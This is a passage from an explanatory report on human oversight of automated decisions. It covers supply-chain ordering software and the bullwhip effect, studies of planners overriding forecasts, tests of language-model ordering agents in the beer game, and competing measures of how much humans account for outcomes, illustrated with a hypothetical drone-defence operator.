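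Software can also help set terms between firms. MIT Technology Review's *Amazon's automation goes white collar*, which draws on a 2018 Bloomberg report, describes how Amazon's automation spread from ordering to negotiating with major brands. Some former employees found work helping brands deal with the system. If programs on both sides negotiate a price, neither firm's rule sets it alone, so the decision-making unit spans two owners. Each owner can truthfully say that the other had to agree.

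### The bullwhip effect

The *bullwhip effect* is the tendency of orders to vary more than customer demand, and to vary more with each step away from the customer. The engineer Jay Forrester studied such swings at MIT around 1960. According to Chen and colleagues, executives at Procter & Gamble later named the effect after noticing that customers bought nappies at a fairly steady rate, while retailers' orders to wholesalers fluctuated and the wholesalers' orders to the company fluctuated even more.

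In 1997 Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang traced the bullwhip effect to ordinary business practices. Firms update their forecasts, order in batches, inflate their orders when they expect a shortage, and buy ahead when prices are low. Long lead times make the effect worse. Each practice can be sensible for the firm that follows it.

The oat milk example shows that forecasting alone can produce the effect. Ignoring safety stock and case size, suppose the shop sells 40 cartons every day except for one Friday, when it sells 60. The ten-day average rises to 42, which raises the two-day target from 80 to 84. The software orders 60 cartons to replace what the shop sold and four more to reach the new target. When that Friday drops out of the average ten days later, the target falls back to 80, so the software orders 36 cartons instead of 40.

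Each extra carton sold therefore adds 1.2 cartons to the next order and takes 0.2 off a later one. For a lead time of L periods and a forecast that averages the last p periods, these two numbers are 1 + L/p and L/p. If sales on different days are independent, the variance of the orders divided by the variance of demand is

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With L = 2 and p = 10, this is 1.48. Chen and colleagues proved that the ratio can't be lower than this when the firm also recalculates its safety stock from recent sales, and the ratios in their simulations were close to the bound. They also proved that the same bound holds for the combined orders of many retailers that use this rule, so a supplier with 500 such customers can't count on the swings in their orders averaging out.

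Suppose a wholesaler supplies the shop, a factory supplies the wholesaler, and both follow the same rule as the shop. If each firm sees only its neighbour's orders, the ratios multiply, and the factory's orders vary at least 1.48³ = 3.24 times as much as demand. If all three see what customers buy, the lead times add up to six days instead, and the lower bound is 1 + 2 × 6/10 + 2 × 6²/10² = 2.92. The table shows how these figures change with the settings.

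| Lead time at each stage | Days in the average | One stage | Three stages, neighbour's orders only | Three stages, shared sales data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 10 | 1.48 | 3.24 | 2.92 |
| 5 days | 10 | 2.50 | 15.6 | 8.5 |
| 2 days | 30 | 1.14 | 1.49 | 1.48 |

Once the firms share the sales data, all three forecasts use that data and the same formula, so the firms in effect have a single forecaster. An error in the shop's sales records affects all three forecasts at once. The swings continue because each firm still adjusts its own target whenever the forecast moves, and the lead times magnify every adjustment. Sharing helps much more when lead times are long.

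With short lead times, averaging over 30 days instead of ten reduces the swings far more than sharing does, but the forecast then takes a month to catch up with a lasting change in demand. A fixed target would remove the effect completely, since each order would replace the last day's sales, but the firm would then be ignoring changes in demand.

Someone chose ten days rather than thirty, though nobody chose the resulting swings at the factory. Anyone who wants steadier orders has to find the people who made that choice, probably at more than one firm.

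### How often planners override the software, and whether it helps

Planners can usually change a forecast or an order before it takes effect. The main field studies of how they do this are old, but they measured the results unusually well.

The standard study of forecasts is *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009). An earlier version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), covers 66,068 forecasts, mostly from 2004 and 2005, at three manufacturers and a retailer. Software produced a forecast for each product, and staff from departments such as marketing and production met to review it. The manufacturers changed between 61 and 92 percent of their monthly forecasts. The retailer changed 14 percent of its weekly forecasts in one product group and 8 percent in another.

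Whether this helped depended on the direction of the change. The table gives the average error as a percentage of actual sales, after the researchers trimmed the most extreme values.

| Adjustment | Software's error | Error after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers raised the forecast | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| Manufacturers lowered it | 46.9 | 26.6 |
| Retailer raised it | 32.1 | 64.9 |
| Retailer lowered it | 40.9 | 28.5 |

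The averages make the manufacturers' increases look a little worse than they typically were. Their median error fell slightly when they raised forecasts, from 20.2 to 17.6 percent, so a minority of bad increases must have caused much of the harm. The retailer's median error, by contrast, doubled. About half of its increases were in the wrong direction, meaning that sales came in below the software's original forecast. Fildes and colleagues attribute the pattern to optimism.

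*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar and colleagues, 2010), a Dutch-led study, examined 19,417 combinations of product and shop in five supermarkets. Shop managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. Their changes improved on the software's advice because they took account of the work of unpacking and shelving, which the software ignored, and of the extra sales from fuller shelves. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a field experiment presented in 2022, was less favourable to managers' timing. According to the talk's abstract, managers kept postponing orders that the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing.

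Fildes and colleagues could check the software's forecast and the adjusted one against the same sales. But a shop places only one version of each order, so a study of past orders has to estimate what the other would have led to. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, avoided that problem by running an experiment with an American retailer of car parts, whose software flagged slow-selling products for removal from shops. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of the software's choices, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). For 12 months and more than 30,000 products, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some shops and ignored them in others, with the shops assigned at random.

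The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall but raised it by more than 23 percent for products new to the market. The software had no sales history for these products, while the buyers talked to suppliers who knew what was starting to sell. The experiment was about which products to keep, so the percentages don't apply to order quantities. The explanation probably does, since it also fits the supermarket managers, who knew how much work a delivery would cause. Overrides tend to help when people know something specific that the software doesn't.

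### Orders that nobody touches

Before Amazon removed most of its buyers' judgement from purchasing, it tested how much that judgement added. In trials after 2011, it randomly assigned some products to new buying algorithms and others to the traditional process. Amazon Science reports that people could still overrule the algorithms but seldom did. Around 2014 the company fully automated buying for whole categories, and it says that it then had products in stock more often at lower cost. According to Inside Retail (2025), the division responsible now runs buying and stock placement worldwide.

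Smaller operations are adopting similar automation. Software from Atomic, a Boston startup, automates 90 percent of purchasing across hundreds of the delivery company DoorDash's DashMart shops, and employees handle the exceptions it flags, as PYMNTS's *DoorDash Hands 90% of DashMart Purchasing to AI* (2026) reported in December. Macy's moved a forecasting tool for replenishment from a pilot to broader use in September, according to Stroh's *Macy's rolls out AI inventory replenishment tool* (2026). Walmart says its AI agents help decide where to keep stock and help coordinate deliveries.

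A high percentage can describe quite different arrangements. Slimstock, which sells ordering software, reports in a customer success story that staff at the Dutch supermarket chain Hoogvliet adjust only 2 percent of the software's recommendations. Hoogvliet's staff are supposed to check the orders, so even if the figure is exact, they might change so few because the advice is excellent or because they have stopped reading it. At DashMart, as with the requests that software answered for the drone supervisor, much depends on who sets the threshold for an exception.

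### Language models that place orders

A conventional ordering program applies a formula, and a person can look up its settings. Researchers have begun to replace the formula with *large language models*, AI systems that read and write text. They mostly test these models in the *beer game*, a classroom exercise that grew out of Forrester's work. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each decides every week how much to order. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. Human players usually produce a severe bullwhip effect, partly because they forget goods already on the way and order them again.

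Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave each of the four roles to a language model and compared the resulting costs with those of more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. The best arrangement, which used the small model Qwen-3 4B, had costs up to 80 percent lower than those of the student teams.

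In 30 games with identical customer demand, chains run by GPT-5 mini cost 3,927 on average and 8,644 in the worst game. Long and colleagues call this instability the *agent bullwhip*, because the differences between runs of the Qwen model were barely visible at the retailer but grew towards the factory. Taking a majority vote among 100 answers for each order didn't eliminate it. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lacked a stable ordering policy, so asking again mostly reproduced the same faults.

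Simple limits worked better. A fixed budget for each firm cut costs by 25 percent with GPT-5 mini and by 41 percent with Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3 percent with Qwen. Whoever sets the budget limits how much a model can order when it overreacts, but doesn't decide its ordinary orders. Showing every firm the customers' current demand also reduced costs, by between 7 and 38 percent depending on the model. The stronger models did worse with a five-week history and an analysis than with the current figure alone.

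Student teams are a weak comparison, however, because a company considering a language model probably already has a formula. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) compared three small language models with two simple rules in a chain of four firms. A rule that passed on each order unchanged added almost no variation under normal conditions. A textbook rule like the one for oat milk multiplied the variance of demand by about six at the retailer and 41 at the supplier. The language models multiplied it by 7 to 25 at the retailer and 13 to 179 at the supplier, including games with a fire at the supplier's plant. Chains run by the language models also earned less than those run by the simple rules in five of six comparisons.

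The main cause was batching. Two of the models ordered nothing in 39 to 60 percent of their decisions and then placed large orders, although frequent small orders cost nothing extra. The firms used a public message board mainly to share their stock levels, orders and forecasts, but large swings still occurred. Amar didn't run the games without the board, so it may still have reduced the swings. Results from identical games differed by a factor of up to 17, so the exact figures and any ranking of the models are unreliable.

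One of Amar's technical problems matters to anyone auditing such a system. In the first round, 22 of 288 requests to one model failed, and the program recorded each failure as an order for zero units. In the order log, these zeros looked the same as zeros a model had chosen. A fallback rule decided those 22 orders, though its programmer may not have thought of it as an ordering policy.

Language models are most attractive when the relevant information comes in words, such as a storm warning. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested this use in a simulated supply chain that imported goods through a port with a 50 percent chance of closing for three days. Customers bought four units a day on average, so the expected shortage was 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 units, a reasonable first guess at how much extra the importer should stock.

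The models' chains ordered up to about four times as many extra units as a chain that followed that calculation. Most also stocked up at the retailer and the wholesaler, which the port doesn't supply directly. On average, the warning raised costs for all four models' chains, though the increase was statistically significant for only two. The same warning slightly lowered costs under the best conventional rule.

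Under a conventional rule, someone has to set the size of the response to a 50 percent warning. Joo and colleagues point out that a language model sets it itself. The model and its instructions together determine the response, and a planner has no setting to look up. The company can learn how strongly the model reacts only by testing it, ideally many times, but it can limit the reaction with a budget or a maximum order.

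These are simulations that mostly use small, cheap models, and Long and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than anything else they varied, so stronger models may place far better orders. Joo and colleagues also cite work in which agents that negotiated with one another reduced the bullwhip effect. But the agents in the typhoon study were told to minimise the cost of the whole chain, and real firms would probably tell each agent to pursue its own firm's profit.

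### Small corrections and unreviewed settings

People overseeing a supply network can easily intervene in the wrong place, because they can see individual orders but usually can't see the settings. Suppose a planner sees the empty oat milk shelf and adds a case to that evening's order. The next evening, the software counts the extra 12 cartons as stock and orders one case fewer. When the software orders up to a target, adding a case once only makes those cartons arrive a day earlier. That helps a manager who wants to avoid unpacking on a busy Saturday, but it doesn't correct a target that is too low.

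Suppose deliveries now take three days, but the software still assumes two. The target should be 3 × 40 + 1.65 × 10 × √3 = 149 cartons, so the software's target is 46 too low. A planner would have to add four cases every evening to compensate for this one product in this one shop. If the supplier delivers 400 products to 500 shops, the same wrong lead time affects 200,000 targets. Correcting the lead time fixes all of them, while a planner who spends two minutes on each order would need almost seven hours to adjust 200, a thousandth of the total.

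A list of exceptions may not reveal the mistake. If the software flags orders that look unusual compared with its own targets, all 200,000 orders will look normal. People may also no longer choose the setting. Dollar General uses a software platform to manage lead times, ordering schedules and coordination with suppliers (Stroh, 2026, *Dollar General deploys AI across distribution centers, stores*). A planner there would need to check both the lead time and how the platform arrives at it.

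The retailer in the study by Fildes and colleagues may have had this problem. Its staff adjusted thousands of forecasts one at a time, yet repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate on average than either the software's forecasts or the adjusted ones. Fildes and colleagues suspect that some of the adjustments were meant to make up for a poor forecasting method. If so, the planners were correcting individual forecasts when the method was at fault, and reviewing it would have helped more than holding meetings about individual products.

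Larger companies have more at stake in such settings. An Amazon vice president says that a change of a few percentage points in the company's overall forecast amounts to several warehouses' worth of goods. Another recalls that the groups who managed stock by spreadsheet in 2011 already had an "illusion of control". Automation doesn't necessarily make the remaining oversight easier. Amazon has hundreds of people who answer questions from sellers and others, such as why their stock has gone up, and they must investigate each one manually.

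Override logs can help a company find the settings that need attention. If planners keep making the same correction to the same kinds of product, the rule is probably missing something. Van Donselaar and colleagues, for example, built a method that learned from the supermarket managers' changes and adjusted the software's advice automatically. It spread the work of handling deliveries more evenly than the managers had, while keeping about the same amount of stock.

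## Measuring how much of the outcome humans account for

A log of overrides can help identify a bad setting, but it is a poor measure of how much the people in a system affect the outcome. To compare it with other measures of human influence, suppose an airfield uses software to defend against attack drones. The software classifies every approaching object and recommends firing or holding fire, and an operator confirms or changes each recommendation. In one year, 1,000 objects approach. The software recommends firing at 200 of them, and the operator fires at 190 of those. The operator also fires at 8 of the other 800.

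| Count | What it records | Result for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | Decisions that a human confirmed | 100% |
| Override rate | Outcomes that differ from the recommendation | 1.8% |
| Pivotality | Whether a different human choice would have changed the outcome | 1, the maximum, for every object |
| Human share | Variation in the outcomes that the recommendations don't explain | 17% |

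All four results describe the same operator in the same year, and the arithmetic is right in each case.

### Sign-offs and overrides

The sign-off count is 100 percent because the procedure requires sign-off, and it would be the same if the operator had confirmed every recommendation without reading it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), doesn't accept such confirmations as evidence that a human decided. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who reads the answers of candidates whom software has marked green, but only glances at the answers of those marked red before rejecting them. Legally, those rejections are solely automated decisions, even though a human clicked the button each time. The green candidates may get real consideration, so one hiring process can contain both human and automated decisions.

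The override rate at least depends on what the operator did. But 18 changes in 1,000 cases is a rate of 1.8 percent, or 5 percent if one counts only the recommendations to fire. The rate depends even more on what people are reviewing. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the AI company's programming agent approve 97 percent of its requests for permission to take a single step, but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. Anyone who saw only the first figure would conclude that users have little influence on the work.

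Sign-offs and interventions can also move in opposite directions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer steps but interrupt the agent more often. They may therefore be supervising more closely even though they sign off less often.

### Whether one choice could have changed the outcome

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No voter could have changed the result alone, yet it would be odd to conclude that none of them helped to cause it. Chockler and Halpern, who are computer scientists, therefore count how many other votes would have to change before a given voter became decisive, or *pivotal*. If the smallest such number is N, the voter's degree of responsibility is

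1 / (N + 1).

In the 11–0 election, five other votes would have to change before any one voter became pivotal, so each voter gets 1/6. If the result is 6–5, every winning voter is already pivotal and gets 1.

The same formula works for the five drones that search a hillside. If all five report a survivor and the alert needs three reports, two other drones would have to change theirs before any one drone became pivotal, so each gets a score of 1/3. If the alert needs all five, each gets 1. These scores aren't shares of a whole, since they add up to 5/3 under the first rule and 5 under the second. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the degree of responsibility "does not act like probability at all". But Chockler (2016) points out in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that it matches, at least roughly, how people assign responsibility.

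Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure, the degree of *blame*, to account for what a person knew. It is the degree of responsibility the person could expect to have, given what they knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

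At the airfield, the operator makes the final decision and so gets 1 for every object. The software usually gets 1 too, because a different recommendation would usually have changed the operator's choice. Both scores are correct, but they don't show how to divide the influence between the operator and the software. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) adds that the formula applies to one known set of actions with one known outcome. A designer choosing between two systems needs an average over future events.

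### The human share, from scratch

Douer and Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, measure how well the machine's output alone predicts the system's actions. They attribute whatever remains unpredictable to the human.

To measure unpredictability they use *entropy*, which is the average surprise of an outcome. The surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits. An event that is certain carries no surprise, the fall of a fair coin carries one bit, and a one-in-eight event carries three, because it takes three halvings to get from 1 to 1/8. To find the entropy H, one multiplies the surprise of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

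H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

Let Z be the final action at the airfield. The operator fired at 198 of the 1,000 objects, so someone who knows only that total faces an uncertainty of

H(Z) = 0.198 × 2.34 + 0.802 × 0.32 = 0.72 bits per object.

Now let Y be the software's recommendation. If it is to fire, the operator fires with probability 0.95, which leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty. If it is to hold fire, the operator fires with probability 0.01, which leaves 0.081 bits. Since the software recommends firing a fifth of the time, the average uncertainty that remains is

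H(Z|Y) = 0.2 × 0.286 + 0.8 × 0.081 = 0.12 bits.

The human share is the part of the original uncertainty that is still there once one knows the machine's output:

human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z) = 0.12 / 0.72 = 17 percent

The share is zero if the recommendation always determines the action, and one if the action is statistically independent of the recommendation. In the full definition, Y also includes everything the machine measured and inferred to reach its recommendation.

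The 17 percent is much larger than the 1.8 percent of changed outcomes because entropy gives extra weight to rare events. When the software recommends firing, the operator refuses one time in twenty, and each refusal carries 4.3 bits. The 17 percent measures predictability, not the operator's share of the decisions or the blame.

### Adding the commander

A commander at the airfield decides when the software may recommend firing, and opens the surrounding area for this half the time. All 200 recommendations to fire come from those periods. When the area is closed, the operator can still fire at something that is about to hit the base. If the operator's 8 unprompted shots are spread evenly over the cases in which the software recommended holding fire, the base fires at 193 of the 500 objects that arrive while the area is open and 5 of the 500 that arrive while it is closed.

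Knowing whether the area is open therefore reduces the uncertainty about whether the operator will fire from 0.718 to 0.521 bits. Knowing the recommendation as well reduces it to 0.122 bits.

| Source of the variation | Bits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The commander's choice to open or close the area | 0.196 | 27% |
| The software's recommendation, once one knows the commander's choice | 0.400 | 56% |
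| The operator | 0.122 | 17% |

The human total rises from 17 to 44 percent because the system boundary moved. Nobody did anything differently and the same objects were fired on, but part of what had counted as the machine's contribution turned out to be the commander's.

The 27 percent also depends on the order of the calculation. The commander influences the firing only through the software's recommendations, so someone who already knows the recommendation learns nothing more about the firing from the commander's choice. If the analyst starts with the software, it accounts for 83 percent and the commander for none. Douer and Meyer's formula starts with the software, so it would still give a human share of 17 percent with the commander included.

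*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) uses the opposite order for text that people write with AI. Its measure starts with the human's input and calculates how much of the information in the finished text comes from it. The same method gave the commander 27 percent. Starting with the earliest choice seems more reasonable for a chain of command, since the commander acts before the software and partly determines its recommendations. But an organisation that wants to report a high human percentage can get one by choosing the order and the boundary, so the percentage means little unless the organisation also states both.

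### What the model predicts for a weapon operator

Douer and Meyer applied their measure to a weapon much like the one at the airfield. In their model, every object either is a target or resembles one. The machine and the operator each observe a different property of the object, such as its appearance or its electromagnetic signature, and each gets a noisy reading that tends to be higher for targets. An observer's *sensitivity* is the difference between its average reading for targets and its average reading for other objects, in standard deviations.

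An observer with a sensitivity of 1, who draws the line halfway between the two averages, classifies 69 percent of objects correctly. This rises to 84 percent with a sensitivity of 2 and 93 percent with a sensitivity of 3. A machine with a sensitivity of 2 therefore makes about half as many mistakes as an operator with a sensitivity of 1.

| Machine's sensitivity compared with the operator's | Human share |
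|---|---|
| Less than a third | Almost 100% |
| Equal, both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, both high | 40–60% |
| More than twice | Below 20% |
| More than three times | Close to zero |

These figures describe an ideal operator, who knows exactly how reliable the machine is and combines its output perfectly with their own observation. The model assumes that the operator's errors are unrelated to the machine's, and that the operator weighs false shots against missed targets as the designers did. In the main calculation, a fifth of the objects are targets. Douer and Meyer found the same pattern with other values, and have since compared the model's predictions with people's behaviour in the laboratory.

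Under their formulas, an ideal operator of sensitivity 1 working with a machine of sensitivity 2 fires in 92 percent of the cases where the machine reports a target and in just under 1 percent of the others. The human share is then about 20 percent. The operator at the airfield behaves almost like this, so a low share isn't by itself a sign of automation bias. The operator may know the machine is better and act accordingly.

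The human share of the outcome rises when the operator and the designers want different things. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the human share is under 10 percent if the operator and the designers agree on how serious different mistakes are. It rises to between 40 and 50 percent if the operator requires evidence more than ten times stronger or weaker than the machine's threshold for firing. The operator then has a reason to disregard the machine's advice, even though the machine is better at recognising targets.

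Douer and Meyer also found that humans account for the same share of the outcome whether they are in the loop or on the loop. This is because the model records only which action the human chose, not whether they had to press a button to fire or to stop the shot.

This equivalence disappears when operators run out of time. Suppose the airfield's operator is busy with something else for a random half of the objects. If the system needs approval to fire, it does nothing in those cases, and the human share is 51 percent. If it fires on its recommendation unless the operator objects, the share is 10 percent. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model leaves out time, which is a serious omission when a supervisor has ten seconds to cancel a landing. The 51 percent is also questionable, since most of it comes from the operator's absence.

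Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands for a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", and that policies calling for meaningful human control have the same problem. Their model supports this warning well enough, because it includes an operator with full authority and almost no effect on the outcome. They also suggest that as machines improve, the realistic choices will be to let them act alone or to restrict their use, but this relies on the measure more than is justified.

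### Operators who break the measure

The table compares the airfield's operator with five imaginary colleagues who handle the same 1,000 recommendations.

| Operator | Outcomes changed | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| The airfield's operator | 1.8% | 17% |
| Reverses a random tenth of the recommendations | 10% | 57% |
| Does the opposite of every recommendation | 100% | 0 |
| Refuses one shot, at an airliner, and otherwise agrees | 0.1% | 1.3% |
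| Studies every object and always reaches the software's conclusion | 0 | 0 |
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 |

Random reversals give the highest score in the table because the measure attributes to the human any part of the outcome that the machine's output can't predict. Douer and Meyer assume that there is no noise inside the system, so the remaining uncertainty can come only from the human. This is a fair account of causes, since the operator's arbitrary choices did change who was shot at. But the human share is unsafe as a target, because a company that had to reach 20 percent could do so by encouraging arbitrary overrides.

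The operator who always does the opposite scores zero for the same reason. Anyone who knows the software's recommendation can predict the action exactly, even though the operator never follows it.

The refusal to fire at the airliner may be the most valuable decision any of these people made all year. It barely changes the measured human share of the outcome because entropy depends on how often events happen, not on how much they matter. An analyst could calculate the share separately for high-stakes objects, but the log may contain only a handful of them.

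Of the last two operators, one works hard and would have made the same choices with the software switched off, while the other contributes nothing. Their logs are identical, so no formula that uses only the recommendations and the actions can tell them apart. The same problem makes the measure awkward for comparing systems. In the model, a skilled operator with an equally skilled machine has a lower share than a poor operator with a poor machine, partly because the skilled pair agrees more often.

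The formula also gives no credit to people who never appear in the log. Someone chose how much evidence the software needs before it recommends firing, and that choice influenced all 200 recommendations, but the formula counts it as the machine's contribution. Counting that person as a human input, like the commander, wouldn't help. The setting stayed the same all year, and a constant has zero entropy, so it explains none of the variation even if it determines everything the system does. The commander's 27 percent would also have disappeared if the commander had left the area open permanently.

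The ICO also declines to count designers, for a different reason. It argues that people configure a hiring tool long before anyone applies, so they can't directly influence a particular decision. That answers a rejected candidate who wants to know whether a human considered the application, but anyone asking why the tool keeps rejecting a certain kind of candidate would start with the people who configured it.

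Douer and Meyer's formula requires *stationarity*, meaning that the people, the machine and the surroundings behave the same way throughout the period. It also requires a record long enough to be typical. Operators learn and get tired, so an analyst may have to calculate the human share separately for shorter periods and check whether it stabilizes. Where the underlying probabilities are uncertain, Douer and Meyer recommend varying them to see how much the result changes. They would also like to account for time by including how fast information reaches people and how much of it they can handle.

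### A single past event

In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals. The chief executive resigned, and an inquiry found that the bank had not acted on a warning from its own risk systems. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) asks whether ignoring a warning that turns out to be right is always a fault.

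For repeated decisions in the past, Douer and Meyer use the same formula as before. A single event has no distribution, so its entropy can't be calculated. If the machine acted entirely on its own, as when a car brakes without the driver, the human contribution is zero. If the human chose the action, they propose two other measures.

One of them estimates how much of the evidence came from the human. It compares three probabilities that an object is hostile, based on the machine's output alone, the operator's own observation alone, and both together. The human's part is larger when the combined estimate is closer to the operator's than to the machine's. With D for the distance between two estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, it is

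D(combined, machine) / [D(combined, machine) + D(combined, own)].

In airfield terms, their worked example assumes that a fifth of all objects are hostile and that the software flags one. The probability that this object is hostile is 72 percent on the software's evidence alone and 1 percent on the operator's observation alone. Together they give 8 percent, which is much closer to the operator's estimate, so the human's part is 79 percent. The human's part is this large, even though the software is generally the better judge, because the operator had unusually clear evidence here.

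The other measure is how reasonable the choice was. Suppose a correct choice earns 10 points, firing at a harmless object loses 10, and missing a hostile one loses 20. Holding fire then has an expected value of 0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6 points, and firing has one of −8.4. The score for an action is e raised to the power of its expected value minus that of the best action. Holding fire, the best action, scores 1, while firing scores e⁻¹⁶, which is nearly zero. In the example, the operator holds fire and the object turns out to be hostile. The choice was still entirely reasonable, although it would be wrong in 8 percent of such cases.

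Separating bad decisions from bad luck in this way is useful, for example in an inquiry into a case like UBS. The evidence measure also works better than the human share when people and machines agree. If the operator's observation and the machine's output lead to the same estimate, the human's part is 50 percent under the evidence measure and zero under the human share.

But both measures need facts that are hard to recover. The evidence measure describes what a perfectly rational person would have concluded from the observations. An investigator can find out what was on the operator's screen, but not easily what the operator noticed. The reasonableness score also depends on the units used for the points. Dividing all the points by ten changes nothing about the choice, yet it raises the score for firing from almost zero to 0.20. Douer and Meyer note that their scores nearly always come out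 close to 0 or 1, but this is partly due to the size of the numbers in their example.

### Comparing the system with a human alone

Some of these problems come from considering only what actually happened. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) compares what the human and machine do together with what the human would have done alone. Suppose tests suggest that the airfield's operator, working alone, would wrongly fire at 4 in 1,000 objects, and at 7 in 1,000 with the software. The extra 3 in 1,000 measure the blame for introducing the software. The paper then reduces this figure if the software makes decisions cheaper.

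Qi and colleagues also assign responsibility for single mistakes in systems that settle confident cases themselves and pass uncertain ones to a human. The drone company would have such a system if its software approved landings whenever the image model was at least 95 percent confident. If the supervisor would have recognised the fenced lawn in the picture, the garden landing was avoidable, and responsibility falls on the AI and whoever designed the rule for passing cases on. If the supervisor would have made the same mistake, the supervisor is responsible when the software passed the case on, and the AI and the designer are responsible when it didn't.

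This measure counts the person who chose the 95 percent threshold, whom the human share leaves out. It also distinguishes a careful operator from one who approves everything unread, provided someone can find out what each would do without the machine's recommendation. For a few dozen objects, the airfield could have operators record their own judgement before they see the recommendation. For a fleet of a hundred drones, there may be no realistic way to run the system without the machine, and so nothing to compare it with.

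Some of the assignments of responsibility are debatable. Qi and colleagues hold the AI and the designer responsible for not passing a case to the supervisor, even when the supervisor would have made the same mistake. They argue that an AI should always consider that a human might help, but this applies a standard of good conduct rather than measuring what caused the outcome. Blanks and colleagues would also object to holding the AI responsible, since they think only a human or an organisation can answer for an action.

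An easier improvement is to record why people override. ICO's *Human review* asks organisations to log each override and the reason. The reasons would identify the operator who reverses recommendations at random and show that the single refusal saved an airliner. The log wouldn't help assess the two operators who never override anything, because it would have no entries for them.

### Tracing goals and requirements

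In 2026 researchers began to trace the choices that come before the output, mainly in conversations with AI assistants. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, a tool that divides each task into goals and each goal into requirements. A requirement is the smallest item that can be checked, such as a rest stop after lunch in a travel plan. A language model then traces each requirement to the remarks that created or changed it. It also looks for indirect influence, as when the assistant's draft leads the user to ask for something new.

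In 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning, the assistants accounted for 11 to 26 percent of the shaping of goals, but at least 96 percent of carrying them out. They rarely set the overall aim, but contributed between a third and almost half of the individual requirements in writing, data analysis and planning. In simulations, their share of the requirements rose from 31 to 70 percent when the simulated users gave vaguer instructions, so people who give vague instructions leave more decisions to the assistant, whether or not they mean to.

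Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 programming sessions. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude, the company's AI. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. The drone company's manager and onboard software divide decisions in a similar way.

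Tracing can credit people for a choice that never varies, which the human share cannot do. If the airfield's designers had kept a record of their discussions, a tracer could identify who decided how much evidence the software needs, even though the setting stayed the same all year. But tracing doesn't measure effects, so a requirement to display distances in metres counts as much as a requirement never to fire towards the village, unless someone assigns weights. Kim and colleagues found no relationship between the number of requirements and the quality of the result.

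The traces also depend on a language model's reading of the conversation. Kim and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found it more than 90 percent accurate. They describe the scores as estimates that require the full record, which few organisations have for decisions made in meetings.

People seem to learn something from such traces. Ten participants in the study by Kim and colleagues reviewed an analysis of their own conversations, then lowered their estimate of how much of the work they had carried out themselves, by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. One agreed with the result but said they "didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". The group was small, and the scores they were shown may have swayed their answers.

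In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) argues that even a perfect trace would leave out what matters most for accountability. One scientist reviewing a paper may take an objection from an AI, check it independently and be able to defend it, while another may submit the same objection without understanding it. The trace shows the same origin in both cases. Ye proposes that institutions identify the judgements for which a particular person must be able to explain the reasoning, answer challenges and correct mistakes. At the airfield, that would mean occasionally asking the operator to justify a shot, including shots the software recommended.

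A small trial by Kim and colleagues supports Ye's point. Two graduate students acted as teaching assistants and used CoTrace to review how two students had used an AI for an assignment. The reviewers largely agreed about what the AI had done, but one gave the first student a mark of 0 and the other left the original mark of 100 unchanged.

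## Testing whether supervisors use the influence they have

Two of the airfield's imaginary operators never override the software. One studies every object and the other approves everything without looking, yet their logs are identical. To tell them apart, someone has to change what the operators see and check whether their answers change. Researchers have run many experiments of this kind, mostly with students and volunteers, and have found that some people trust machines too little and others trust them too much.

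### Weak judges with strong machines

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2020) tested the predictions of their own model against people's behaviour. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors in a factory, accepting or rejecting rectangles one at a time. Defective rectangles tended to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths of the two groups overlapped. A red or green light showed the verdict of an imperfect classification system.

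Douer and Meyer varied how much the groups overlapped so that half the students had a sensitivity of 1 and the other half had a sensitivity of 2.3. Every student worked on 100 items with a weak system, which had a sensitivity of 1, and 100 with a strong system, which had a sensitivity of 2.3. The first 50 items with each system were mainly for practice. Afterwards the students rated how much they had contributed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

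| Student | System | Human share, predicted | Human share, measured | Contribution the students felt |
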